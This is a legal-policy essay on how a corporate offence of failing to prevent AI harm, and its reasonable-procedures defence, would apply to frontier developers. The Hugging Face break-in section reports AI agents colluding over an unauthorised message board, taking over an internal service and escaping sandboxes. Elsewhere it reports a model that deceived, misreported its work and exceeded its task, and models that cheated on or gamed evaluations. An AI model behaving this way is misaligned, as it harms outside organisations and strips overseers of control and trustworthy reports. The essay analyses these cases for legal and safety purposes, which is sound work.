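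The last company has 20 staff and tests its clients' network security. It downloaded a freely available model, trained it further on hacking tasks with a modest 10²² operations, and sent it into a client's network, but the model strayed into a neighbour's network. Slabe's offence might not cover such a company, and the frontier laws mostly would not. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that New York's Act excludes companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models. The Act does count further training towards the 10²⁶ operations, but coverage also depends on how much computing the company itself has used. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the computing power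 used to train the original.

Such companies start from models that are only slightly behind the best. In September 2026 Xiaomi said that its downloadable MiMo-V2.6-Pro had scored 46.3 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, according to SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family*. At the end of that month Claude Opus 5.5, which is not downloadable, led the index with 58 points. The best score three weeks earlier had been 53. The index does not measure danger, and a general score is little guide to a model that somebody has trained to hack, so a court should not assume that a downloadable model is too weak to matter.

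The adapter's precautions should match what it changed and what it controls. It should have tested the hacking ability it added and checked whether the extra training had made the model less likely to refuse harmful requests. It should also have blocked the agent from all network addresses except those on a permitted list. If it had not, its defence should fail, because the block would have taken an afternoon to set up. Nobody could reasonably expect it to repeat the original developer's tests for biological weapons, unless its training had touched on biology. A court would judge the original developer mainly on what it did before publishing the weights. New York's Act expressly leaves large developers free to argue that somebody else is responsible for the harm.

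### Rules that take longer than models

A precaution that is reasonable for one model may be inadequate for its successor. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first launch that it treated as High for cybersecurity. Seven months later, on 1 September, it named Astra as its first model at the Critical level. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute estimated that the length of task the best models can complete four times out of five, as METR measures it, was doubling every 4.2 months.

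| Process | Time taken | Growth in task length at that pace |
|---|---|---|
| A code revision that takes a year | 12 months | 7 times |
| Ofcom's first online safety codes, from the Act to their start | Nearly 17 months | 16 times |
| The EU's first AI Act standard, from request to adoption | 38 months | More than 500 times |
| The UK fraud offence, from the Law Commission's paper to its start | 39 months | More than 600 times |
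| The Skansen case, from the last attempted payment to conviction | 4 years | More than 2,700 times |

The last column extrapolates the trend and is not a forecast. The trend may slow, METR considers its measurements unreliable for tasks longer than 16 hours, and a model that can do longer tasks is not necessarily more dangerous. But even if the trend slowed to a quarter of its pace, the length of tasks that models can do would more than quadruple in the three years it took to produce the European standard.

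The laws' thresholds will also change slowly. California's officials only advise on the definitions. New York's officials need not report on possible updates until January 2028, and Illinois's officials have until January 2029. The FRONTIER Act would require a review of its thresholds every two years, and any change then could not take effect for at least 180 days.

### Which date counts

Under the fraud offence, a company has to prove that its procedures were reasonable when the fraud took place. An AI developer makes several decisions before a harm occurs, and a court should judge each one by what the developer knew or should have found out by the time it made that decision.

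Suppose a developer releases a model on 1 March after careful testing. On 10 June researchers publish a way round its filters, and on 1 August a criminal uses their method to attack a bank. The jury should judge the release by what the developer could have known in March, and the failure to fix the filters by what it could have known in June and July. A developer that did everything right in March could therefore still be convicted for not fixing the filters. If the developer had published the model's weights, it could not have fixed the filters in June, and the jury would have to ask whether it should have foreseen in March that somebody would get round them.

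An agent's conduct and the damage it causes may also be months apart. If the agent plants malicious code in March that destroys data in October, the jury should judge the developer's containment as it stood in March. But the developer also had seven months to search its logs, so the jury should consider whether a competent search would have found the code.

English judges have long warned against hindsight. In *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), two patients were paralysed after operations in 1947 because disinfectant had seeped into their anaesthetic through invisible cracks in the glass containers. Nobody knew at the time that this could happen. The Court of Appeal found no negligence, and Lord Denning said the court must not look at the accident "with 1954 spectacles". He added that a hospital that continued the practice after a warning had appeared could not complain if found negligent.

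Warnings may not be enough to keep jurors from judging with hindsight. In an experiment reported in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), Kamin and Rachlinski asked people whether a city should pay for extra precautions against a flood. Three quarters of those who decided beforehand thought a flood too unlikely to justify the cost. Most of those who considered the same decision after a flood thought the city negligent for not taking the precautions. A procedure meant to reduce the effect of hindsight made no significant difference.

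Limiting the evidence may work better than jury instructions. The court could appoint an expert to read the dated safety files of several developers, without knowing which of them had later caused harm, and to say which precautions were reasonable. The expert might guess, since there are only a handful of frontier developers, but this would still be fairer than asking someone who already knew. A legislature could also borrow the American federal rule that generally bars evidence of later repairs as proof of negligence. Developers could then improve their safeguards after an incident without the prosecutor using the improvements to prove that they had been negligent.

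Protection against being judged in hindsight should not excuse a developer for failing to find out what its model could do. For example, a developer that never tested its model for hacking cannot rely on not having known that it could hack.

### Keeping the benchmark current

**Capability triggers** tie a precaution to what a model can do, so the standard rises as models improve without anyone having to amend it. A code might require developers to cut off outside connections during training once a model can break into well-defended networks unaided. The rule would apply equally to a large laboratory and a company with 45 staff. It would have to begin when a developer could no longer rule out the ability, because waiting for proof would reward developers for weak testing. The drawback is that a code with triggers for hacking and biological weapons would do nothing about a danger its drafters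 had not foreseen.

If a statute refers to **the latest version of a code**, its technical requirements can change without an amendment. Texas does this with the NIST profile. Critics could fairly object that an agency or committee would then be able to change the criminal law without a vote in Parliament, and that a developer might break a rule published the day before. A notice period would address the second objection, and the FRONTIER Act gives 180 days for new thresholds. But OpenAI went from High to Critical in about seven months, so urgent changes to the code might need to take effect in 30 days.

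King prefers the FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers to technical standards written into law, because verifiers can change their methods as models change. The bill would require licence applicants to explain how their methods will keep pace, and officials would have to revoke a licence if technology made those methods obsolete. These rules would be useful for keeping verifiers up to date but less helpful to a jury, which would have to determine which method was current at the time of the alleged offence.

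**A duty to update after incidents** would deal with unforeseen dangers. The three state laws require developers to review their safety frameworks only once a year. Developers must report critical safety incidents to officials within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois, but the public will get only anonymised annual summaries. A rival whose model has the same weakness might therefore learn nothing useful for months.

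When aviation regulators find a dangerous fault in a type of aircraft, they order every operator to inspect or repair it by a fixed date. An AI regulator could similarly send developers an alert describing how an agent had escaped, and give them 14 days to record whether they had the same weakness and what they would do about it. A developer that ignored the alert and then suffered the same escape could be found negligent, just as Lord Denning said a hospital could be if it continued a dangerous practice after being warned.

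The regulator would have to decide who received the alerts. Publishing them in full would help attackers, but sending them privately requires a list of developers. New York will publish the names of large frontier developers that have filed disclosure statements, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026), and the FRONTIER Act would also register only the larger companies. Neither the company with 45 staff nor the adapter would be on those lists. Any company that trains or adapts a model should be able to sign up after an identity check, and one that had not done so would find it hard to persuade a jury that it could not have known.

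## Can any procedures be adequate when no method guarantees safe behaviour?

A regulator's code can recommend only methods that exist, however often it is updated, and no existing method guarantees how a capable AI model will behave. A sceptic might conclude that the procedures defence is useless to a frontier developer. On this view, procedures are adequate only if they reliably prevent the harm, and no known method reliably prevents a capable model from misbehaving. If the sceptic is right, every developer whose model did enough damage would be guilty of a failure-to-prevent offence, whatever precautions it had taken.

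The sceptic's demand for reliable precautions could mean that they must rule the harm out, or only that they must make it unlikely. Nobody can rule out misbehaviour by a capable model, but courts do not demand that. The evidence on whether precautions can make the harm unlikely is more mixed, and it varies with what the model can do and what it can access.

### How far developers can control a model

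According to the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), developers cannot yet guarantee that AI agents will always behave as intended. One of its examples occurred during the Institute's own testing, so expertise alone does not prevent such failures.

Tests give less assurance than they seem to, because a model may behave better when it recognises a test. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported that they had trained two models not to take covert actions. In one of them, covert actions fell from 13 per cent of test runs to 0.4 per cent. But the models misbehaved less when they recognised a test, and the researchers could not rule this out as part of the reason for the improvement, so some of it might disappear in real use. Models can also cheat on tests, which makes scores harder to interpret.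 In July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported finding cheating in all its evaluations of models' cyber capabilities.

The Institute also tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, in simulated cybersecurity work. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the model carried out an unauthorised supply-chain attack, which targets software that other people rely on, in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. In some runs Astra attacked simulated targets after being told explicitly that anything not listed was out of bounds. The Institute ran these tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and said that the model's awareness of the simulation could have influenced some of its behaviour. The result shows what the model may do without those safeguards, but is weak evidence of how often a customer would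 see such an attack.

At a rate like that, the safeguards would have to be very reliable. Suppose, for illustration, that a model attempts something forbidden in 29 per cent of 1,000 sensitive jobs, and that the safeguards stop 99 attempts in 100. There is then about a 95 per cent chance that at least one attempt succeeds. To reduce that to 1 per cent, the safeguards could miss only about one attempt in 29,000. If better training cut the model's attempts to one job in 10,000, the original safeguards would keep the chance at about 0.1 per cent. A developer therefore does not need perfect alignment or perfect containment, provided the two do not fail together.

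Monitoring is supposed to catch unsafe behaviour that training fails to prevent. Typically one AI agent reviews another's actions and the text in which it plans them. The Institute's testing indicates that several properties that make this possible are weakening, so a monitor's success with an earlier model is poor evidence that it will work on the next.

The Institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), were more worried about later models. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, published on 30 November, they wrote that current safety techniques have significant limitations and that there is "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems", according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. They believed that capabilities could advance faster than people's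 ability to oversee and control them, though they were highly uncertain. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, they reasoned that if AI systems write more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies will have to hand the checking to other AI systems, and any mistakes that slip through could affect the next generation of models. The directors also acknowledged that shortages of computing power or training data might slow progress, and that many of their figures came from the developers' internal assessments.

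Developers say similar things about the most advanced systems. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) quotes an OpenAI post saying that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to "robustly align and control them", and that this needs more technical work. A year later, The Business Times reported, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI wrote that humans might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding. A prosecutor would quote such statements to show that the company knew its methods were incomplete. But the statements concern future systems, and a jury should not treat them as admissions about a model on sale today.

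There is also evidence that safety methods improve and that using them matters. A British government press release, DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, reported in December 2025 that testers could get round the safeguards of every system they had tried. But the time they needed to find a general way round them had risen roughly 40-fold between generations of models, from minutes to several hours. That delay would not stop a determined criminal, but it would stop many casual ones and give staff time to notice.

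Some failures have had little to do with the limits of science. Gioino (2026) reports in *We can't trust them completely* that Alan Chan and Sam Manning, research fellows who had written a paper with senior researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, said companies had many times deployed no internal safeguards at all. They were judging from outside the companies and gave no count of cases, but Anthropic has admitted a similar failure. Slabe notes that the company traced three intrusions by its models to test environments that it had failed to seal "due to a misunderstanding". Properly sealed environments would have prevented the intrusions, and better alignment might have too.

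### What impossibility proofs do not show

Sceptics sometimes claim that mathematics has settled the question. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine, for every program, whether it will ever finish running. It follows that no checker can always determine correctly whether a program will ever connect to the internet. If such a checker existed, somebody could wrap any program in a new one that runs it offline and connects to the internet only if it finishes. Checking whether the new program ever connects would then reveal whether the original ever finishes. Henry Rice extended Turing's result in 1953 to every non-trivial property of what programs compute. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca et al., 2021) applies the same reasoning to harm and concludes that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether running it would hurt people.

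These proofs show that no single method works on all programs. It may still be possible to prove that a particular program is safe, and engineers have proved important properties of some small ones, such as the core of an operating system. A developer can also refuse to run any program it cannot check, though this would mean rejecting some safe programs along with the dangerous ones. Software on a computer with no network connection cannot reach a hospital's network, whatever Rice's theorem implies about it.

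The theorem applies equally to payroll systems and aircraft controls, yet everyone accepts that their makers can take reasonable care. This does little to help an AI developer, however, because nobody has proved that a large AI model will behave safely in general, so the developer's defence has to rest on tests and containment.

### Conduct and outcome

If adequate procedures had to prevent all harm, no car maker or hospital could meet the standard. Some experts have come close to recommending it for AI. In 2024, 25 leading AI scientists and governance researchers recommended requiring companies to demonstrate that their systems "cannot cause harm", according to the University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* (2024). They probably didn't mean this literally, since they also recommended safety cases, which allow for some remaining risk.

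French lawyers distinguish a duty to achieve a result from a duty to use proper means. A carrier has to deliver the parcel it accepts, whereas a surgeon has to operate competently and is not in breach just because the patient dies. The existing failure-to-prevent offences impose the second kind of duty, because Parliament gave companies a defence that matters only after prevention has failed. A conviction also condemns the defendant, which makes sense only if the defendant could reasonably have acted differently.

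Competent conduct is harder to define when the methods are immature. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argued that mature research on AI risks could easily take decades, and that companies should meanwhile try out imperfect safety practices and keep improving them, as they do with their products. He suggested that critics should look less at whether a company's framework is rigorous and more at how often the company revises it, and whether it lists and eventually resolves its open questions. A jury could assess a developer in the same way. A developer that wrote "we do not know whether this monitor works on longer tasks" in March and had tested it by May would be in a much better position than one whose list of open questions had not changed for a year.

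But learning by trial works only if the errors are small. It is acceptable for a company to discover that its filters are weak because customers extract rude jokes, but not because somebody makes a weapon. For risks as serious as weapons, the developer needs a reason to think the model is safe enough before the trial, and sometimes it won't have one.

### Risks that nobody should run

For such cases, the British safety regulator HSE's 2001 guidance *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* divides risks into those that are broadly acceptable, those that are tolerable if the operator has reduced them as far as is reasonably practicable, and those that are unacceptable whatever the benefits. An operator with an unacceptable risk must reduce it or, unless the circumstances are exceptional, give up the activity. HSE proposed treating the risk of a major industrial accident that would kill 50 or more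 people as unacceptable if its chance is more than one in 5,000 a year.

If no method makes it tolerable to run a particular model, the adequate precaution is not to run it. Every developer can do that, and it works, because a model that nobody has trained cannot attack anyone. Lesser versions of the same precaution include training the model but not giving it tools, using it only inside an isolated network, and releasing it only to selected customers. So the sceptic has shown at most that no procedures are adequate for running some models.

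A developer might object that the law governs how a business carries on its activity and seldom whether it should. That is broadly true of negligence claims, but workplace safety law can also stop an activity. Under section 22 of the Health and Safety at Work Act, an inspector who thinks an activity involves a risk of serious personal injury can order it to stop until the employer has dealt with the danger. An offence for AI could similarly let a jury find that waiting was the only reasonable precaution.

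HSE's figure would be hard to apply because experts' estimates could fall on either side of it. One of a developer's experts might think that a model has a one in 100 chance each year of helping somebody cause 50 deaths, while another might say one in 100,000. A developer that had to prove its risk was tolerable would probably fail, so courts that insisted on such proof would in effect prohibit the most capable models. The sceptic's argument is strongest here. HSE's figure is for deaths, so a court could be less demanding where the worst plausible harm was financial, and could then weigh what would be lost by waiting against the harm that waiting would prevent.

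The decision counts as a procedure only if the developer set a rule before it came under pressure to release. The rule needs to cover which findings would stop the model, who decides, and how the company checks that staff are no longer using it.

### The model that OpenAI did not release

OpenAI made a decision of this kind on 28 September 2026. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the company had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, in October, but shelved the release after internal tests. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor, did not always report accurately what it had done, and tended to go beyond its authorised task without asking. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that it had become better at finishing difficult work but sometimes used outside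 tools or services even when that could be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" and that safety always involves a trade-off.

OpenAI's decision is good evidence that a leading developer can withhold a valuable model. The company announced it a day before its annual developer conference, and The Free Press Journal's *More Deceptive Than Predecessor* calls it a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds. A competitor that released a model with similar test results would struggle to argue that withholding it was impracticable. Anthropic's decision in November to delay pretraining (the first, largest stage of training) of a new model by at least six weeks is similarly useful evidence. The Business Times quotes its chief executive, Dario Amodei, calling the delay "very substantial" in a race where American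 companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

It is weaker evidence that OpenAI was applying a test of tolerable risk. Jain told the Wall Street Journal that the model had done worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, which the newspaper did not name. A company can consistently compare each model with the last and still have started from an unsafe one. The predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, stayed on sale although it had carried out the simulated attacks in the Institute's tests. OpenAI might reply that the released version is safe enough because it has safeguards that were absent from those tests, but a jury would want to see the argument for that.

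A company that shelves a release also still has the model and can use it internally. OpenAI intends to find out what went wrong and to keep refining the underlying model, and Jain described the company's bar as particularly high for models that users will get. Slabe's offence would cover internal use. If an internal copy of GPT-6.1 Astra had broken into a network in October, the decision to shelve the release would have helped the prosecution, because it proved that OpenAI knew the model tended to exceed its instructions. The company would have needed to show that it had also restricted what its own staff could do with the model. In a separate decision that month, OpenAI paused training, evaluation and other use involving tools for its most capable models, which is a more relevant precaution against that risk.

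### Liability without fault

Others accept that careful developers will sometimes cause disasters, but think those developers should pay anyway. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published a model bill for American states. Its *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* would declare developing, training and releasing frontier models an abnormally dangerous activity. Developers would be strictly liable for catastrophic harm, meaning they would have to pay however careful they had been.

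The bill defines catastrophic harm as 100 deaths, 500 substantial injuries or illnesses, more than $1 billion of property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Deaths, injuries and losses can accumulate over 12 months, so a widely used model could reach the threshold through many small accidents. All the frontier developers that contributed to a model would be jointly liable, while businesses that only use it would be exempt. A developer that published a model's weights would be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes for five years. Developers could not defend themselves by showing that the model had acted autonomously or contrary to its design.

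The bill draws on the old legal idea of strict liability. People who use explosives or keep wild animals generally have to pay for the harm they cause, because even a careful keeper's tiger may escape. American courts consider several factors when deciding which activities to treat this way, including how grave the danger is, how common the activity is, how valuable it is to the community, and whether reasonable care can eliminate the risk. The law professor Gabriel Weil has argued that frontier AI development should be treated like keeping wild animals, as Slabe reports. In this respect, the sceptic's complaint that alignment is imperfect supports strict liability better than it supports abolishing the defence.

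The case for strict liability depends largely on whether ordinary care could have prevented the harm. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v American Cyanamid* (1990), thousands of gallons of a toxic chemical leaked from a railway tank car near Chicago, and the railway wanted the manufacturer to pay regardless of fault. Judge Richard Posner refused, because carelessness had caused the leak and ordinary negligence law could deal with that. Unsealed test environments and missing internal safeguards look like similar failures of care. A model that deceives its developer despite the best available training and monitoring would be more like a tiger, which is dangerous however carefully it is kept. Supporters of strict liability therefore have to concede that ordinary care could have prevented many of the failures known so far, and that their case rests more on what later models may do.

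The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) also makes the practical point that victims cannot prove negligence when the evidence is inside the developer's laboratory. Slabe solves the same problem by making the developer prove that it took care. The Institute's summary claims that the public cannot trust these companies to take reasonable care, which is different from saying that reasonable care is not enough. If the problem is carelessness, a court that examines the companies' precautions is a suitable remedy.

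### Careful developers and useful models

Slabe has some sympathy with Weil, especially where the aim is to compensate victims, and he would accept strict liability for regulatory breaches such as missing a reporting deadline, but he rejects it for a serious crime. The US Supreme Court has mostly confined strict criminal liability to regulatory offences with modest penalties. He thinks convicting a company that was ready to prove it had done everything right would weaken the condemnation a conviction is meant to express. He also argues that damages only move money between two parties, whereas a criminal court can order a company to withdraw a model or build a compliance programme under supervision.

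His other objection is that strict liability would deter useful work. He says that transporting nuclear waste serves one purpose, so society loses little if the law discourages some of it, while the benefits of AI are not limited in this way. He undervalues the transport of nuclear waste, which hospitals and power stations produce, but his worry is sound. Suppose that after every reasonable precaution a model still has a 2 per cent annual chance of causing £4 billion of damage, an expected cost of £80 million a year. The model is worth £500 million a year to its users and sellers, of which the developer keeps £60 million as profit. A strictly liable developer would withhold it, and society would lose a net £420 million a year.

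If the same model were worth only £70 million in total, the result would reverse. A developer that had to pay only when careless would release it and keep its £60 million, and society would be £10 million worse off. The economist Steven Shavell explained in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) that a rule based on carelessness generally makes people take precautions but gives them no reason to do less of something that remains dangerous. Slabe has to concede this point. A jury could partly correct the problem by asking whether it was reasonable to run the model at all, but jurors are badly placed to estimate what a model is worth to the public.

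Strict liability also has a gap, because a company cannot pay more than it has. If the developer has assets of £1 billion and no insurance, its expected bill falls from £80 million to £20 million, and it will release either model. Weil proposed in 2024 that courts should award punitive damages in smaller cases for the larger disaster the company had risked, and that developers should have to carry insurance. Both ideas would help, though insurers would face the same dispute over whether the annual risk is one in 100 or one in 100,000.

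A legislature could combine the two by making developers pay for the harm whatever precautions they took, and convicting only those that cannot prove their precautions were reasonable. Slabe's article leaves room for this, and the Future of Life Institute's bill expressly preserves other claims. But the model bill applies only to catastrophes, so the victims of a £30 million break-in that disrupted no critical infrastructure would still have to prove negligence if the developer was acquitted.

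## How would the defence have applied to the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face?

OpenAI, outside investigators and California's attorney general have published enough about the break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to show how a trial under Slabe's proposed offence might have gone. No prosecutor has charged OpenAI over the break-in, no court has found anyone at fault, and no offence of failing to prevent AI harm appears to exist anywhere.

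The actual cases are civil. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports on a September suit that OpenAI says has no merit. Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed the company under consumer protection law, according to Kanchwala's *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*. The fullest accusations are in the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November, in which the state accuses OpenAI of unfair business practices and creating a public nuisance. No court has tested those allegations.

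### What happened

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that the company never meant to release. The research model did most of the damage. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards so that the results would show the models' full abilities. The agents worked in sandboxes with no direct internet access, but they could fetch software through an internal service. A security tool monitored the research environment.

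OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but roughly 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face without any person telling them to.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
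|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an unauthorised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | An alert leads on-call staff to the ExploitGym test, and they advise that it need not stop |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken control of the internal software service, and take it offline |
| 7 July | Cyber evaluations resume after repairs |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
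| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing who was responsible |
| 19 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems starts an investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in, tells Hugging Face and begins containment |

OpenAI noticed suspicious activity eight days after the break-in began. The alert concerned its own systems, so none of its controls had detected the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July and had stopped all training and use of the research model by 25 July. It has since put high-risk code in stronger sandboxes, behind two separate layers of network controls. It also extended its monitoring of models' written reasoning to more training and evaluation, and arranged for severe alerts to reach staff at any hour.

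### Was the harm serious enough?

The prosecution would first have to prove harm above the threshold, for which Slabe gives no figure. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained passwords for its live systems and downloaded four private collections of source code. Hugging Face said the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, which appeared to be connected with the tests, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The company reported no effect on other customers' models or data.

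Nobody died, so the case would have failed under a threshold based on deaths and injuries. Under a financial threshold, the prosecution would have needed to know what Hugging Face spent on investigating, rebuilding systems and replacing passwords, and that figure does not appear to be public. If the statute had treated breaking into another company's live systems as serious harm in itself, the prosecution would have met the threshold easily.

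Existing American laws set a higher threshold. Slabe cites an analysis by Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena, who concluded that the new state AI laws arguably did not even require OpenAI to report the incident. He accepts that the damage was contained, but thinks a criminal court should be able to decide whether OpenAI's precautions were reasonable. He must therefore want a threshold low enough to cover an intrusion that caused limited damage. To set it that low, a drafter would probably have to name unauthorised access as a separate kind of harm.

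OpenAI has also told California that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that these are the company's own reports, not 80 confirmed attacks. A court would have to judge each incident separately unless the statute allowed prosecutors to add them together.

The other elements would cause less trouble. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes the research model as "released", whereas OpenAI says that only a few of its staff used it. This would not matter, because Slabe counts internal use as deployment. OpenAI might argue that flaws in Hugging Face's software had contributed to the harm. But a burglar's employer could hardly escape blame because the victim had left a window open, so that would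 be a weak answer.

Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before knowing who was behind it. Its chief executive later said he believed there had been "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. A lack of malicious intent would not be a defence, because the prosecution would not have to prove intent.

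### The evidence on each benchmark

| Benchmark | For OpenAI | Against OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Standards | **Not public:** whether a certificate covered the research environment | **Known:** staff found a serious failure on 5 July and tests resumed two days later |
| Its own framework | **Known:** the framework required safeguards during development only for Critical models | **Disputed:** California says OpenAI broke its internal policies |
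| Safety case | **Not public:** the results of the tests OpenAI says it ran on the sandbox | **Known:** OpenAI proposed safety cases for training only in late September |
| Outside review | **Known:** OpenAI let outsiders investigate within weeks | **Not public:** whether any outsider had reviewed the environment beforehand |
| Earlier warnings | **Disputed:** whether OpenAI missed the signs or ignored them | **Known:** staff saw signs in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July |

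Certification to ISO/IEC 42001 would have made little difference. The standard requires an organisation to correct failures and deal with their causes, so the jury would want to know what OpenAI had done about the failure of 5 July. OpenAI had repaired the flaw that the agents used, but not the underlying cause, which was that agents were trying to get out of their test environment.

OpenAI could fairly say that it had followed its published framework, since it did not place any model at the Critical level until September, but this mainly shows that the framework covered testing inside the company too lightly. California's allegation about internal policies would be more damaging if true, because breaking a rule designed to contain models is good evidence of carelessness. The state also says OpenAI had assured the public that it tested models under strict control and constant oversight. OpenAI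 accepts that its monitors of models' reasoning did not run on these evaluations.

No safety case for the July tests appears in the public accounts. Writing one would have forced OpenAI to explain why agents with reduced safeguards could not harm outsiders. The argument would have rested almost entirely on the sandbox, and it would have failed on 5 July, when staff learned that agents had taken over a service connected to the sandbox. Under the kind of rule OpenAI proposed in September, the company would have had to be ready to pause the affected work until it had a new argument.

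METR's outside investigation came too late to prove anything about the precautions in place, though it would help the jury understand the agents' behaviour. Three people spent six days at OpenAI, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from what they published. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. METR says it was conscious of not wanting to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, but it stands by its findings. Its remit excluded the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation and OpenAI's planned changes. The published review therefore does not assess the decision to resume testing on 7 July, which would probably be the centre of the trial.

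### Seventh of July

OpenAI's best argument is that it responded properly to what it knew. On 5 and 6 July its staff withdrew a password that agents had been sharing, blocked the known flaw, restricted what agents could request and reported the problem to the software's maker. The agents then got out through a different flaw that nobody had known about. A jury that looked only at the flaws might well acquit OpenAI.

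The prosecution would reply that OpenAI did not need to predict the particular flaw. By 7 July its staff had evidence that agents in the same evaluation would attack their surroundings, and the company restarted the work without adding the monitoring it already used elsewhere. OpenAI reports in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that before the incident it was monitoring many of its frontier training runs and most of its internal coding agents. It estimates that its current system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in.

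That estimate probably overstates how much the missing precaution would have helped, because it describes the system OpenAI had in late August, after studying the incident and improving its monitors' ability to recognise this sort of behaviour. An alert would also have helped only if staff had acted on it, and on 27 June they had investigated one and let the test continue.

Even so, the lack of monitoring would be hard to defend. OpenAI had a good reason to switch off filters that block hacking, but a monitor that blocks nothing does not lower the test score. The extra computing is a better excuse, since OpenAI later put it at about 20 per cent, but OpenAI would have needed it only for its most dangerous tests.

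The prosecution might also criticise the tasks. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board came from that group. Some were probably impossible, and the agents kept trying. This criticism is weaker, because it is hard to tell an impossible task from a very hard one, and very hard tasks are the most useful for measuring a new model. A developer could instead have limited how long agents worked on a task that no model had solved.

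OpenAI would say that the early signs were clear only in hindsight. An internal team noticed the message board in late May, but according to the technical report, its significance was not apparent to the leaders who dealt with the failure in July. A jury might believe this and still convict, because passing warnings to the people who can stop a test is itself a precaution, and OpenAI admits to weaknesses in how it escalated early signs.

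OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, describes a similar problem with another model. The company had paused internal access to that model, which was trained for long tasks, after it failed in ways that evaluations had missed. According to IT Brief New Zealand, OpenAI had restored limited access several weeks before the report was published, so the pause must have come before the July tests. The episode would help OpenAI by showing that it could stop using a model when problems appeared, but it would also make it harder to argue that nobody expected persistent models to misbehave.

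CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that an OpenAI spokesperson complained that California was singling out the company for a problem all the major laboratories had found. The Decoder reports that METR had documented dozens of incidents across the major companies, which supports the complaint. At trial, though, the argument would hurt OpenAI more than it helped, because if every laboratory knew about the problem, OpenAI should have expected it too.

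On the public evidence, OpenAI would probably fail to prove its defence, because it restarted the tests without the monitors two days after finding a serious compromise. The sandbox's failure alone would not rule out the defence, since a flaw nobody knew about can defeat even a careful company's controls. A dated record could change the result if it showed that somebody had asked on 6 July whether the agents would try again and had a good reason to think the existing controls would hold.

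The jury should give little weight to OpenAI's statement that the incident "should never have occurred", since a careful company could say the same. It also should not treat the changes made after July as proof of earlier carelessness. But the American rule against such evidence has an exception that would let the prosecutor respond if OpenAI claimed that monitoring these tests had not been feasible. The prosecutor could then point out that OpenAI began monitoring them within weeks.

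### Anthropic's three intrusions

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own cyber evaluations. Anthropic found that its models had reached the internet and compromised the systems of three organisations. According to Mondaq, the details Anthropic released suggest that the models did not deliberately escape, and that a misunderstanding between the company and its evaluation partner left the test environments connected to the internet by mistake.

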